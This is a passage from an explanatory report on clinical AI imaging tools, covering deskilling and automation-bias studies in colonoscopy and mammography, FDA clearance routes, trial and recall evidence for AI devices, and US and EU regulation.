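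The study did not randomly assign doctors to work with or without the detector, and it had no comparison group that never used it. Detection rates also fell unevenly. The five female doctors went from 37.5% to 22.4%, while the 14 men went from 25.2% to 22.4%, a change that could easily be due to chance. Rates fell most at centres that started with high ones, as would happen if their first results were partly luck. The number of advanced adenomas per colonoscopy did not change. The study gives good reason to investigate whether doctors lose skill, but it is too weak to establish that they do.

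### Replies and later studies

The best follow-up so far comes from Norway. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with a detector. Yuichi Mori had also worked on the Polish study. They measured the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres:

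| Doctors | Before | With detector | After its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven with 100 to 1,000 earlier colonoscopies | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six with more than 1,000 | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The less experienced doctors found more polyps while the detector was on. Neither group's detection rate changed significantly from the first period to the last. For the experienced doctors, the odds of finding a polyp after the detector was removed were 0.93 times the original odds, with a 95% interval from 0.76 to 1.12. This interval is compatible with a fall from 28.3% to about 23%, so the trial does not rule out a moderate loss.

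It also tested something slightly different, because the Norwegian doctors had stopped using the detector, whereas the Polish ones still used it on other days. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues suggest that a loss of skill may be temporary. Their measure also left out polyps smaller than 5 millimetres, which a less attentive doctor is probably most likely to miss. The less experienced doctors had up to two years to improve through ordinary practice, which could have hidden a loss of skill.

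*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) found no decline in unaided detection over three years at a Japanese centre with detectors in half of its examination rooms. It too could not separate the effect of the detector from that of growing experience. A detector may even help beginners learn. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reports that trainees taught with one later did better, but the study included only six doctors.

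*Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of the effects of AI on clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of lost skill only in the Polish study. Even so, Lenharo (2026), in *Is AI ruining our skills?*, cites a survey in which 77% of US physicians worried about losing skills by relying too much on AI.

### Following a wrong suggestion

Loss of skill affects doctors' work without the machine, while automation bias affects them as they use it. Researchers can study automation bias more easily, by deliberately giving doctors wrong advice. In a letter about the Polish study, Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) also distinguish an acute failure of judgement from the gradual change in skills that occurs when a tool reliably does a task and doctors practise it less. They consider this gradual change unsafe only if hospitals let doctors lose the abilities they need when the software is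 absent or wrong.

Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to rate mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale of suspicion. Each mammogram came with a rating that supposedly came from an AI system. The researchers had in fact chosen the ratings themselves. After ten mammograms with correct suggestions, which could build trust, the radiologists read 40 more, of which 12 had a wrong suggestion. The share of mammograms they rated correctly was:

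| Radiologists | Suggestion correct | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 11 inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| 11 moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| 5 very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the very experienced radiologists were wrong more often than right when the suggestion was wrong. The suggestions alone were correct for 28 of the 40 mammograms, or 70%. By the figures in the table, the inexperienced radiologists checking the suggestions would get only about 62% right on such a set, which is worse than the suggestions alone, and the very experienced ones would get about 71%, which is hardly better.

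An error rate of 30% is far higher than a hospital should accept, and radiologists might be more careful with real patients. The percentages also compare readings made with correct suggestions to readings made with wrong ones, rather than aided readings to unaided ones. The experiment is still strong evidence that people with years of training can accept a machine's errors even when their job is to catch them.

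A detector can also influence people before it gives any advice. Budzyń and colleagues cite a mammography experiment in which readers were worse at detecting cancer when they expected AI support, and an eye-tracking study in which doctors moved their eyes less during colonoscopy with a detector. A doctor who waits for the detector to mark a polyp may search less of the screen and overlook one that the detector has also missed.

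### Who gains from help

*Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists* (Yu, Moehring and colleagues, 2024) examined how AI predictions affected 140 radiologists who looked for 15 kinds of findings on chest X-rays. Some became more accurate with the predictions and others less accurate. Neither years of experience, nor specialisation in chest images, nor familiarity with AI tools reliably predicted who would benefit. Radiologists with poor unaided results did not consistently gain more either.

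The quality of each prediction mattered more. Wrong predictions made the radiologists less accurate, as in the mammography experiment. A hospital therefore cannot assume that AI will help its weakest readers and leave its best ones unharmed. The Norwegian trial found that less experienced doctors gained most, but it involved a different task and only 13 doctors. Measuring each doctor's results would be safer than going by seniority.

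### When the doctor's errors follow the machine's

Suppose a network misses a share m of cancers and a doctor working alone misses a share h. The pair misses a cancer only if both do, assuming that the doctor accepts every correct flag. The chance of this depends on the correlation ρ between their misses:

P(both miss) = m · h + ρ · √( m(1 − m) · h(1 − h) )

If the network misses 10% and the doctor 20%, the first term is 0.02 and the square root is 0.12. Among 1,000 cancers, the network misses 100, and the correlation determines how many of these the doctor finds:

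| Correlation ρ | Missed by both | Network's misses that the doctor finds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 80 |
| 0.25 | 50 | 50 |
| 0.5 | 80 | 20 |
| 0.67 | 100 | 0 |

The doctor's miss rate is 20% in every row. In the last row the doctor catches none of the network's misses, but would still score 80% in a test without the network. Testing the doctor and the network separately therefore cannot show how safe they are together. A hospital has to count how many of the network's errors the doctor corrected.

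Some of the correlation is unavoidable, because a faint tumour is hard for everyone to see. Automation bias adds to it. A second human reader who doesn't know the first reader's opinion may miss the same tumour, but isn't influenced by the first reader. This matters when one reader with AI replaces two independent readers, as happened for most women in the AI group of the MASAI trial.

### Proposed protections

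One remedy is to let the doctor judge the image before seeing the software's result, as the safety net in the German PRAIM study did. Radiologists accepted about half of its alerts, so they did not simply follow or ignore it. This method keeps the first judgement independent and gives the doctor constant practice. But it saves no reading time, and the doctor may still abandon a correct first judgement when the alert appears.

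In colonoscopy, doctors can't easily do this, because they search and decide while the video is running. A full unaided inspection followed by an aided one would nearly double the inspection time, which is probably too much for a procedure already in short supply.

Van de Sande and colleagues want software to show how uncertain each mark is and what in the image it is based on, so that doctors could examine doubtful marks more closely. But softmax scores can be high even when a network is wrong, so developers would first have to check the scores against real outcomes. The display also wouldn't help with polyps the detector misses, because there would be no box to attach a warning to.

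Plain warnings that a detector can be wrong may help more. In their reply to the letters, Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori cite research on nudges that encourage people to think for themselves, including an experiment in which describing a detector as fallible helped people find cancers. They consider this benefit possible but unproven for doctors in practice.

Several of the letter writers recommend regular work with the detector off, which should preserve some skill. Van de Sande and colleagues add that hospitals should audit aided and unaided results separately. But doctors at the Polish centres already had a lot of unaided practice. The detector was off for 47% of the later colonoscopies in the study, and the detection rate fell in those unaided procedures. If the fall was a real loss of skill, alternating aided and unaided days was not enough to prevent it.

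An audit of individual doctors would also be slow. For an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 28% to 22%, a hospital would need about 810 unaided colonoscopies from each doctor before the change and 810 after. Few doctors perform that many in a few months. A hospital could pool its doctors' results, but then one doctor's serious decline might go unnoticed. Recorded videos with known polyps would test attention more quickly, but not how well a doctor steers the camera.

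### Factory inspectors

There is no comparable evidence on factory inspectors. The accounts from steel mills, car plants and weld testing give error rates for networks, and sometimes for inspectors tested beside them, but none reports how well the same inspectors worked unaided before and after months of using a network. The European nuclear network's warning that a program's marks can sway an inspector is plausible, but nobody seems to have measured the effect in a plant.

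A factory could do so more easily than a hospital, because it can keep defective parts and show them to inspectors again. It could test the inspectors without the network before installation and every few months afterwards, mixing parts with known defects among many sound ones and changing the selection so that nobody remembers it. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in sensitivity from 90% to 80%, the factory would need about 200 inspections of defective parts in each round, for example ten inspectors checking 20 different parts each.

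## Clearance, evidence and recalls of medical imaging software

A steel mill or car plant can usually install a network as soon as its managers trust it, although nuclear operators and a few others need an outside body to qualify the inspection first. A company needs the FDA's permission to sell diagnostic software to US hospitals, but this permission proves less about a product than a hospital might assume.

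### Three routes to the US market

The FDA divides medical devices into three classes by risk, and software counts as a device if its maker intends it for diagnosis or treatment. Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026), a briefing for the US Congress, describes three routes to market:

- 510(k) clearance is the usual route for moderate-risk devices. The company has to show that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale, called the predicate. The FDA compares the intended use, the technology and the results of performance tests.
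- De Novo classification is for new kinds of device with low or moderate risk. They have no predicate, so the company has to show that the device itself is safe and effective. IDx-DR, the eye-screening system, took this route. Such a device can then serve as a predicate for others.
- Premarket approval is for high-risk devices and requires clinical evidence.

A 510(k) application may include tests on stored images, but the company doesn't have to run a trial with patients. This makes sense for products that really are alike, but two networks with the same purpose and the same kind of input image can make quite different errors because they learned from different examples. The seven eye-screening systems tested on US veterans, for instance, differed widely in sensitivity.

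Comparison with a predicate can also pass weak evidence from one product to the next. Suppose a program had a sensitivity of 90% in a good trial, and each successor scores two points lower than the one before, which reviewers accept as equivalent. The fifth successor has a sensitivity of only 80%, although no comparison showed a gap of more than two points. The FDA has no such two-point rule, and its reviewers can ask for better data, but the example shows why each product also needs a comparison with a fixed standard.

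The first product in a chain may have had no sound clinical test. Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026) argue in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* that such gaps spread through generations of products. They infer this from the rules and earlier research, without tracing individual chains.

### The FDA's list of AI devices

The FDA's public list of AI-enabled devices had 1,614 entries in September 2026, according to *The Current State Of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (Mesko, 2026). Of these, 1,553 (96%) had 510(k) clearance, 40 had come through De Novo classification and 21 had premarket approval. Radiology accounted for 1,230 entries, or 76%. The consultancy IntuitionLabs' *FDA-Approved AI Medical Devices List* (2026) gives the same total for the 4 September version, in which the latest decision dates from 29 June. The number of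 new entries per year rose from 18 in 2016 to 335 in 2025.

The total includes whole MRI scanners, ultrasound machines and surgical robots in which AI may play only a small part, so it is not a count of networks that look for disease. One product can also have several entries, because each authorisation gets its own. Philips's EPIQ ultrasound machines, for example, appear five times between April and July 2025. According to the list's web page, FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices*, the agency finds the devices mainly by searching public summaries for AI-related terms, and the list is not comprehensive.

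Not every entry on the FDA's list is a convolutional network. An August 2025 entry, a heart product from Eko Health, has "transformers" in its name. The FDA plans to look for ways to mark products that contain foundation models.

### Trials behind the listed devices

Abulibdeh and colleagues searched for clinical trials of all the AI devices that the FDA had authorised by 5 December 2025. Very few devices had any trial linked to them:

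| | Devices | Share of all devices |
|---|---|---|
| Authorised by the FDA | 1,357 | 100% |
| Linked to a registered trial | 34 | 2.5% |
| Trial results posted in the register | 12 | 0.9% |
| Results published in a journal | 12 | 0.9% |
| Trial measured patient outcomes | 3 | 0.2% |

Of the 34 trials, 28 measured diagnostic accuracy or another substitute for patient outcomes such as death, serious illness and quality of life. Three measured effects on work processes, such as efficiency. Companies sponsored 32 of the trials, and only nine trials reported results for subgroups such as women or older patients. Radiology had 1,059 devices, and three of the trials were linked to them.

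The search could easily miss trials. The researchers' software collected trial numbers from the FDA's 510(k) summaries, so it would not find a trial that a summary did not cite, perhaps because it began after clearance. The researchers also searched PubMed, a database of medical papers, for device names together with outcome terms. They excluded unregistered studies and could not open every summary.

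MASAI, the Swedish breast-screening trial, is probably one of the trials the study missed. The FDA has cleared Transpara, the program used in MASAI, but the study lists no trial run only in one country other than the United States. The "3 actually tested" in the title therefore counts only devices whose trials the search found. The true number is still likely to be small. Even if the search found only one in ten, about 30 of the 1,357 devices (2%) would have had such a trial.

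Some devices on the list hardly need a trial. If software only makes an MRI scan faster, a test of image quality may be enough. The researchers had no comparison group of devices without AI, so their figures don't show whether AI products have weaker evidence than other medical devices. The lack of trials is most worrying for software used to detect disease or decide who needs a doctor, because the trials of colonoscopy and breast screening found effects that tests on stored images could not have measured.

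### Three counts of recalls

*Regulatory Insights From 27 Years of Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Device Recalls* (Chen, Teng and colleagues, 2025) quotes the US definition of a recall, which covers both the removal and the correction of a product that breaks the rules the FDA enforces. A manufacturer that repairs faulty software while hospitals keep using it may therefore be carrying out a recall. Most recalls are voluntary.

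Chen and colleagues, Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025), in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, and Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, all started from the FDA's list but arrived at different numbers:

| Study | Devices studied | Devices recalled | Recalls counted |
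|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | 878 | not given | 162 |
| Lee and colleagues | 950 | 60 (6.3%) | 182 |
| Ren and colleagues | 903 | 43 (4.8%) | not given |

The figures in the last column are larger because one device can have several recalls. Lee and colleagues counted every pairing of a recall number with a device, so a single fault in three products could count three times. Chen and colleagues excluded devices authorized through De Novo classification or premarket approval. Ren and colleagues covered the period to the end of August 2024, whereas Lee and colleagues searched the recall database that November. Three more months are unlikely to explain 17 additional recalled devices, so the two teams probably also matched recalls to devices differently.

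Lee and colleagues found that 79 of the 182 recalls (43.4%) came within a year of clearance, about double the rate for all 510(k) devices. They estimated that 3.4% of the AI devices had a recall within one year of clearance, 6.5% within three years and 8.2% within five, so about two-fifths of the five-year risk falls in the first year. The comparison with other devices is less reliable, because many AI devices were too new to have had a late recall.

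### Clinical studies and the risk of recall

In the study by Lee and colleagues, the odds of a recall were 2.8 times as high for devices without reported clinical validation, with a 95% interval from 1.6 to 4.7. This estimate adjusts for manufacturer type, medical specialty and whether clearance came before 2020.

The raw numbers in the study by Ren and colleagues look similar:

| Clinical performance study | Devices | Recalled |
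|---|---|---|
| Reported | 505 | 13 (2.6%) |
| None | 218 | 17 (7.8%) |
| Information missing | 180 | 13 (7.2%) |

The odds of recall in the second row are (17/201) / (13/492), or 3.2 times those in the first. But most of the difference disappeared when Ren and colleagues adjusted for more than 30 other characteristics. The hazard ratio, which compares the rates at which two groups of devices are recalled over time, was then 1.39 for devices with missing study information compared with those with a reported study, with a 95% interval from 0.84 to 3.52. The data are therefore compatible with anything from a slightly lower risk to one more than three times as high.

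Ren and colleagues also estimated the risk of a recall within a year for a typical radiology product that combines software with equipment and has no safety reports. The risk was 3.7% with a clinical study, 4.9% without one and 5.4% if that information was missing. The estimates were so uncertain that their intervals overlapped almost completely. The researchers nevertheless call missing information one of the most significant factors. They accepted an 80% probability of higher risk as evidence, a lenient standard.

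One reason for the shrinking difference may be that products with their own equipment have more ways to fail. Manufacturers had recalled 12.1% of the products that combined software with equipment and 2.1% of the standalone software. If the true rates were 12% and 2%, and clinical studies made no difference, a group of 200 devices with studies, 20 of which included equipment, would have an expected 20 × 0.12 + 180 × 0.02 = 6 recalls, or 3%. A group of 200 devices without studies, 120 of which included equipment, would have an expected 120 × 0.12 + 80 × 0.02 = 16 recalls, or 8%. The recall rate would be higher in the second group only because more of its devices included equipment.

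The adjustment may also have removed part of the effect that the researchers wanted to measure, because it included problems that doctors and manufacturers had reported after the devices went on sale. Poor testing may cause faults that lead first to these reports and then to a recall. The statistical method also pulled weak effects towards zero, which makes sense with only 43 recalled devices but could hide a moderate effect. Clinical studies may well prevent recalls, but these data can't establish that they do.

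The same caution applies to comparisons between companies. Publicly traded companies made 53.2% of the devices but accounted for 91.8% of the recalls. Lee and colleagues suggest that investors may push these companies to launch too early. But large listed companies also sell more complicated machines to more hospitals, and they may have larger complaints departments. A small company whose software has few users may never hear about a fault.

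### Errors that never lead to a recall

A recall usually begins when somebody notices that a product is malfunctioning. A doctor may discover a missed tumour only years later, and may then blame the radiologist or assume that the tumour was too small to see. False alarms are also easy to overlook when each leads to only one more scan. Ren and colleagues found no relevant safety report for 826 of the 903 devices in the FDA's database or among the notices that manufacturers had published in 18 European countries. This could mean that the devices worked well, that few people used them or that nobody reported the errors.

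Many errors also fall within a product's specification. In its trial, IDx-DR missed about one in eight patients with disease and still met its targets. A clinic with the same miss rate would have no defect to report. Product recall figures therefore can't be used to measure sensitivity or specificity.

Some recalls are unrelated to the accuracy of a network's output. Lee and colleagues attribute 109 of the 182 recalls to diagnostic or measurement errors, but others concerned delays, physical hazards or biochemical hazards. Chen and colleagues found that manufacturers attributed 42% of AI device recalls to software design, compared with 7% of recalls for 510(k) devices in general. That category can include an ordinary programming mistake in the code that displays the image.

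The studies also disagree about the role of users. Manufacturers attributed only two of the 162 recalls in the study by Chen and colleagues to use error. Ren and colleagues, who classified problem reports and safety notices, found that usage problems were the most common kind among recalled devices, affecting 12 of the 43. They conclude that such problems often triggered recalls, but a report about a device may not concern the fault that led to its recall. It is also often debatable whether the user or the design is to blame. If nurses regularly misread a warning about an unreadable image, for example, the warning may be badly designed.

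### Planned changes to a network

The FDA designed its traditional rules for devices that stay largely the same after they go on sale. In *Artificial Intelligence in Software as a Medical Device*, the agency acknowledges that it did not design them for software that keeps learning. A significant change normally requires a new submission, which could discourage a company from correcting a weakness.

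In 2022 Congress allowed companies to submit a predetermined change control plan with their application. The plan describes the changes the company intends to make and how it will test them. If the FDA accepts it, the company can make those changes without a new submission, as long as the device remains safe and effective. The FDA issued final guidance on such plans for AI devices in December 2024 and reissued it in August 2025.

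A company might, for instance, plan to retrain its polyp detector on video from a new endoscope. The plan could require a test on recordings from hospitals that supplied no training data, and allow a release only if sensitivity stays above 90% and false alarms don't increase. Europe's nuclear inspectors are stricter and require a new assessment of every retrained network. The American approach allows faster repairs but depends heavily on a good test.

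Repeated attempts can weaken even a good test. If an inferior version has a 5% chance of passing by luck, the chance that at least one of ten such versions passes is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. A plan should limit the number of attempts or require a second test on new images. Hospitals also need to know when a version changes, because the old threshold may be wrong for the new version.

So far, few products have such a plan. IntuitionLabs cites an industry count of 30 among the 295 AI devices cleared in 2025.

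### Monitoring and hospital accreditation

Manufacturers must report certain harmful events to the FDA, but this system depends on somebody recognising the harm. In September 2025 the agency asked for advice on how to measure the performance of AI devices in everyday use. Congress has since told the agency to report whether it needs new legal powers for such monitoring.

Hospitals will have to do much of the work, since they have the images and can find out what happened to the patients. On 1 December 2026 the American College of Radiology announced what it calls the first accreditation programme for radiology departments that use AI. According to Imaging Technology News' *ACR Creates Radiology Facility AI Accreditation Program* (2026), the programme will start with ten pilot sites in early 2027. Assessors will look at how each site chooses its software, tests it before use, trains staff,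 protects data and monitors results. The programme will also cover some AI software that the FDA does not regulate.

The programme builds on professional recommendations the college had already issued. ACR's *first practice parameter for imaging AI* summarises them. A hospital should keep an inventory of its AI tools and their versions, test each one locally, watch for changes in performance and decide in advance when it would stop using a tool. Deciding this in advance is particularly useful because staff who depend on a tool may otherwise keep finding reasons to continue using it. In the preamble to the full text, the ACR states that its recommendations are not inflexible rules and do not set a legal standard of care.

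Accreditation can show that a hospital has sensible procedures, but it can't guarantee that the hospital sees enough patients to detect a fault. A department that sees three untreated collapsed lungs a month would need almost ten months to collect the 29 cases needed to rule out a miss rate above 10%. By then the manufacturer might have released a new version. Hospitals with the same product and version could pool their cases, but they would still have to compare results by site.

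### Software that writes the report

The next products may describe an image in words instead of giving a score. They would use generative models, which can produce text or images. According to Mesko, the FDA had not authorised any device with generative AI by September 2026.

Several companies are competing to be first with software that drafts radiology reports. In June 2026 the Israeli company Aidoc announced that its First Read software had received the FDA's breakthrough designation (Imaging Technology News, *FDA Grants Breakthrough Device Designation for AI That Drafts Radiology Reports*, 2026). The software analyses a chest X-ray and drafts a preliminary report. In November Harrison.ai announced the same designation for its software, which drafts radiology reports with a foundation model (company press release, *Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation*, 2026). The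 designation gives a product priority in the FDA's review but does not permit its sale or show that it works.

Draft reports are much harder to test than a score for one disease. A network that detects only collapsed lungs can miss one or raise a false alarm. A report can also name the right disease on the wrong side, overstate its size, leave out a second disease or refer to an earlier scan that never took place. Researchers can turn the text into a list of findings and calculate sensitivity for each, but this discards much of what makes a report useful, such as how certain each finding is and which one is urgent.

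Report-writing software also changes the radiologist's role, because it drafts a complete interpretation in fluent language, while many current products mark a suspicious spot. Radiologists may accept errors in the draft, as many accepted wrong suggestions in the mammography experiment. A trial of such software should therefore include drafts with known errors and count how many the radiologists correct.

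On 18 August, the FDA (2026) presented a discussion paper on generative AI devices and asked for comments on how to assess their risks, test them before sale and monitor them afterwards. The agency noted that these devices may carry risks that other AI devices do not. The paper imposes no new duties. Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reports that the FDA wants to draft guidance on generative AI in the 2027 fiscal year. The agency also aims to finish its general guidance on managing AI devices throughout their life, which has been in draft since January 2025.

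According to the Congressional Research Service, some people have suggested regulating generative systems more like health professionals than like devices. An examination like those doctors take would be a useful addition to clinical testing but a poor replacement for it. A system that writes general imaging reports has too many tasks for a separate trial of each, and medical schools do not test doctors on every disease either. But a hospital can supervise a new doctor and learn that doctor's weaknesses, while a software company can install the same flaw in thousands of hospitals overnight.

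### European rules for clinics and factories

The European Union's Medical Device Regulation places nearly all software that informs a diagnosis in a risk class that requires an outside assessment before sale. Private organisations called notified bodies carry out these assessments under government supervision. Manufacturers must evaluate the clinical evidence and keep monitoring the product after sale. They can rely on evidence from an equivalent device only if they have sufficient access to its data.

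Manufacturers also have to issue a safety notice when they correct a product in use. National authorities publish these notices, and Ren and colleagues found 179 separate notices for 39 of the 903 devices on the US list. Devices with these notices were more likely to have had a US recall. A regulator that watched only its own country's reports could miss a useful warning.

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, adds a second set of requirements. An AI system counts as high-risk if it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, that needs assessment by a notified body. This covers most software for detecting disease in images. Its makers will have to manage risks, check the quality of their training data, keep records and make human oversight possible. These requirements were to apply from August 2027, but amendments in 2026 postponed them to 2 August 2028.

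Most factory inspection falls outside the high-risk category of the EU's AI Act. The act lists sensitive uses such as recruitment, policing and access to public benefits, but not checking products for defects. A steel mill can therefore use a network to look for scratches without proving its accuracy to an AI regulator. However, a camera system that stops a press when somebody's hand is in the way has to meet EU machinery rules, because it protects people.

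The stricter duties for high-risk systems would probably also apply if a plant used cameras like Škoda's to rate how well individual workers fit components, because the act's high-risk list includes systems that monitor and evaluate workers. The 2026 amendments moved the starting date for uses on this list from August 2026 to 2 December 2027.

This division matches the risk to people reasonably well when a network checks a car door for scratches, but less well when it inspects welds in a pressure vessel, where a missed defect could kill someone. Protection there comes mainly from industry-specific rules, such as those for qualifying nuclear inspections.

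### The case for lighter rules and for stricter ones

Supporters of lighter regulation can point out that delaying a product that works also leads to deaths. Trials are expensive, and most manufacturers are small. AuntMinnie's *Radiology dominates thirty years of FDA AI device approvals* reports that 502 of the 740 companies with an authorised AI device had only one. Abulibdeh and colleagues, who favour stricter rules, concede that a version of the software may be out of date by the time its trial ends. A large trial might also waste money if the program only measures an organ and a doctor checks the outline.

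The FDA has recently relaxed its guidance on wellness products and on software that supports clinical decisions. According to the Congressional Research Service, an exemption from 510(k) review had also been under consideration for several types of AI radiology device. Supporters of such changes argue that the existing law is flexible enough.

The early spread of computer-aided detection in US breast clinics is an argument for stricter rules. Once clinics have bought a product and insurers pay for it, a disappointing study may have little effect. Lee and colleagues propose requiring either a prospective study before clearance or a temporary clearance that lapses unless the company supplies further evidence.

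Abulibdeh and colleagues want three stages: tests on varied stored data before clearance, a study of at least 500 patients around the time of clearance, and a trial of at least 2,000 patients that measures outcomes important to them. The order is sensible, but instead of being fixed, the number of patients should depend on how often the outcome occurs and how large a difference would matter. At the rate in MASAI's control group, 2,000 women would have only three or four interval cancers in two years, far too few to compare two methods. For a common outcome, a smaller trial could be enough.

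Temporary clearance looks like the better compromise, because patients get access early and the company has a reason to finish its study. England's four-year permission for polyp detectors follows the same idea. This approach works only if the regulator is willing to withdraw a product that doctors have grown used to.

The proposed US exemption is harder to defend for software that detects disease. Without a 510(k) application, manufacturers would not have to compare their software with a predicate device, and there would be no public summary of that comparison. All three research teams that linked evidence to trials or recalls relied on the FDA's public records, so an exemption would make it harder to find out whether lighter rules had caused harm.
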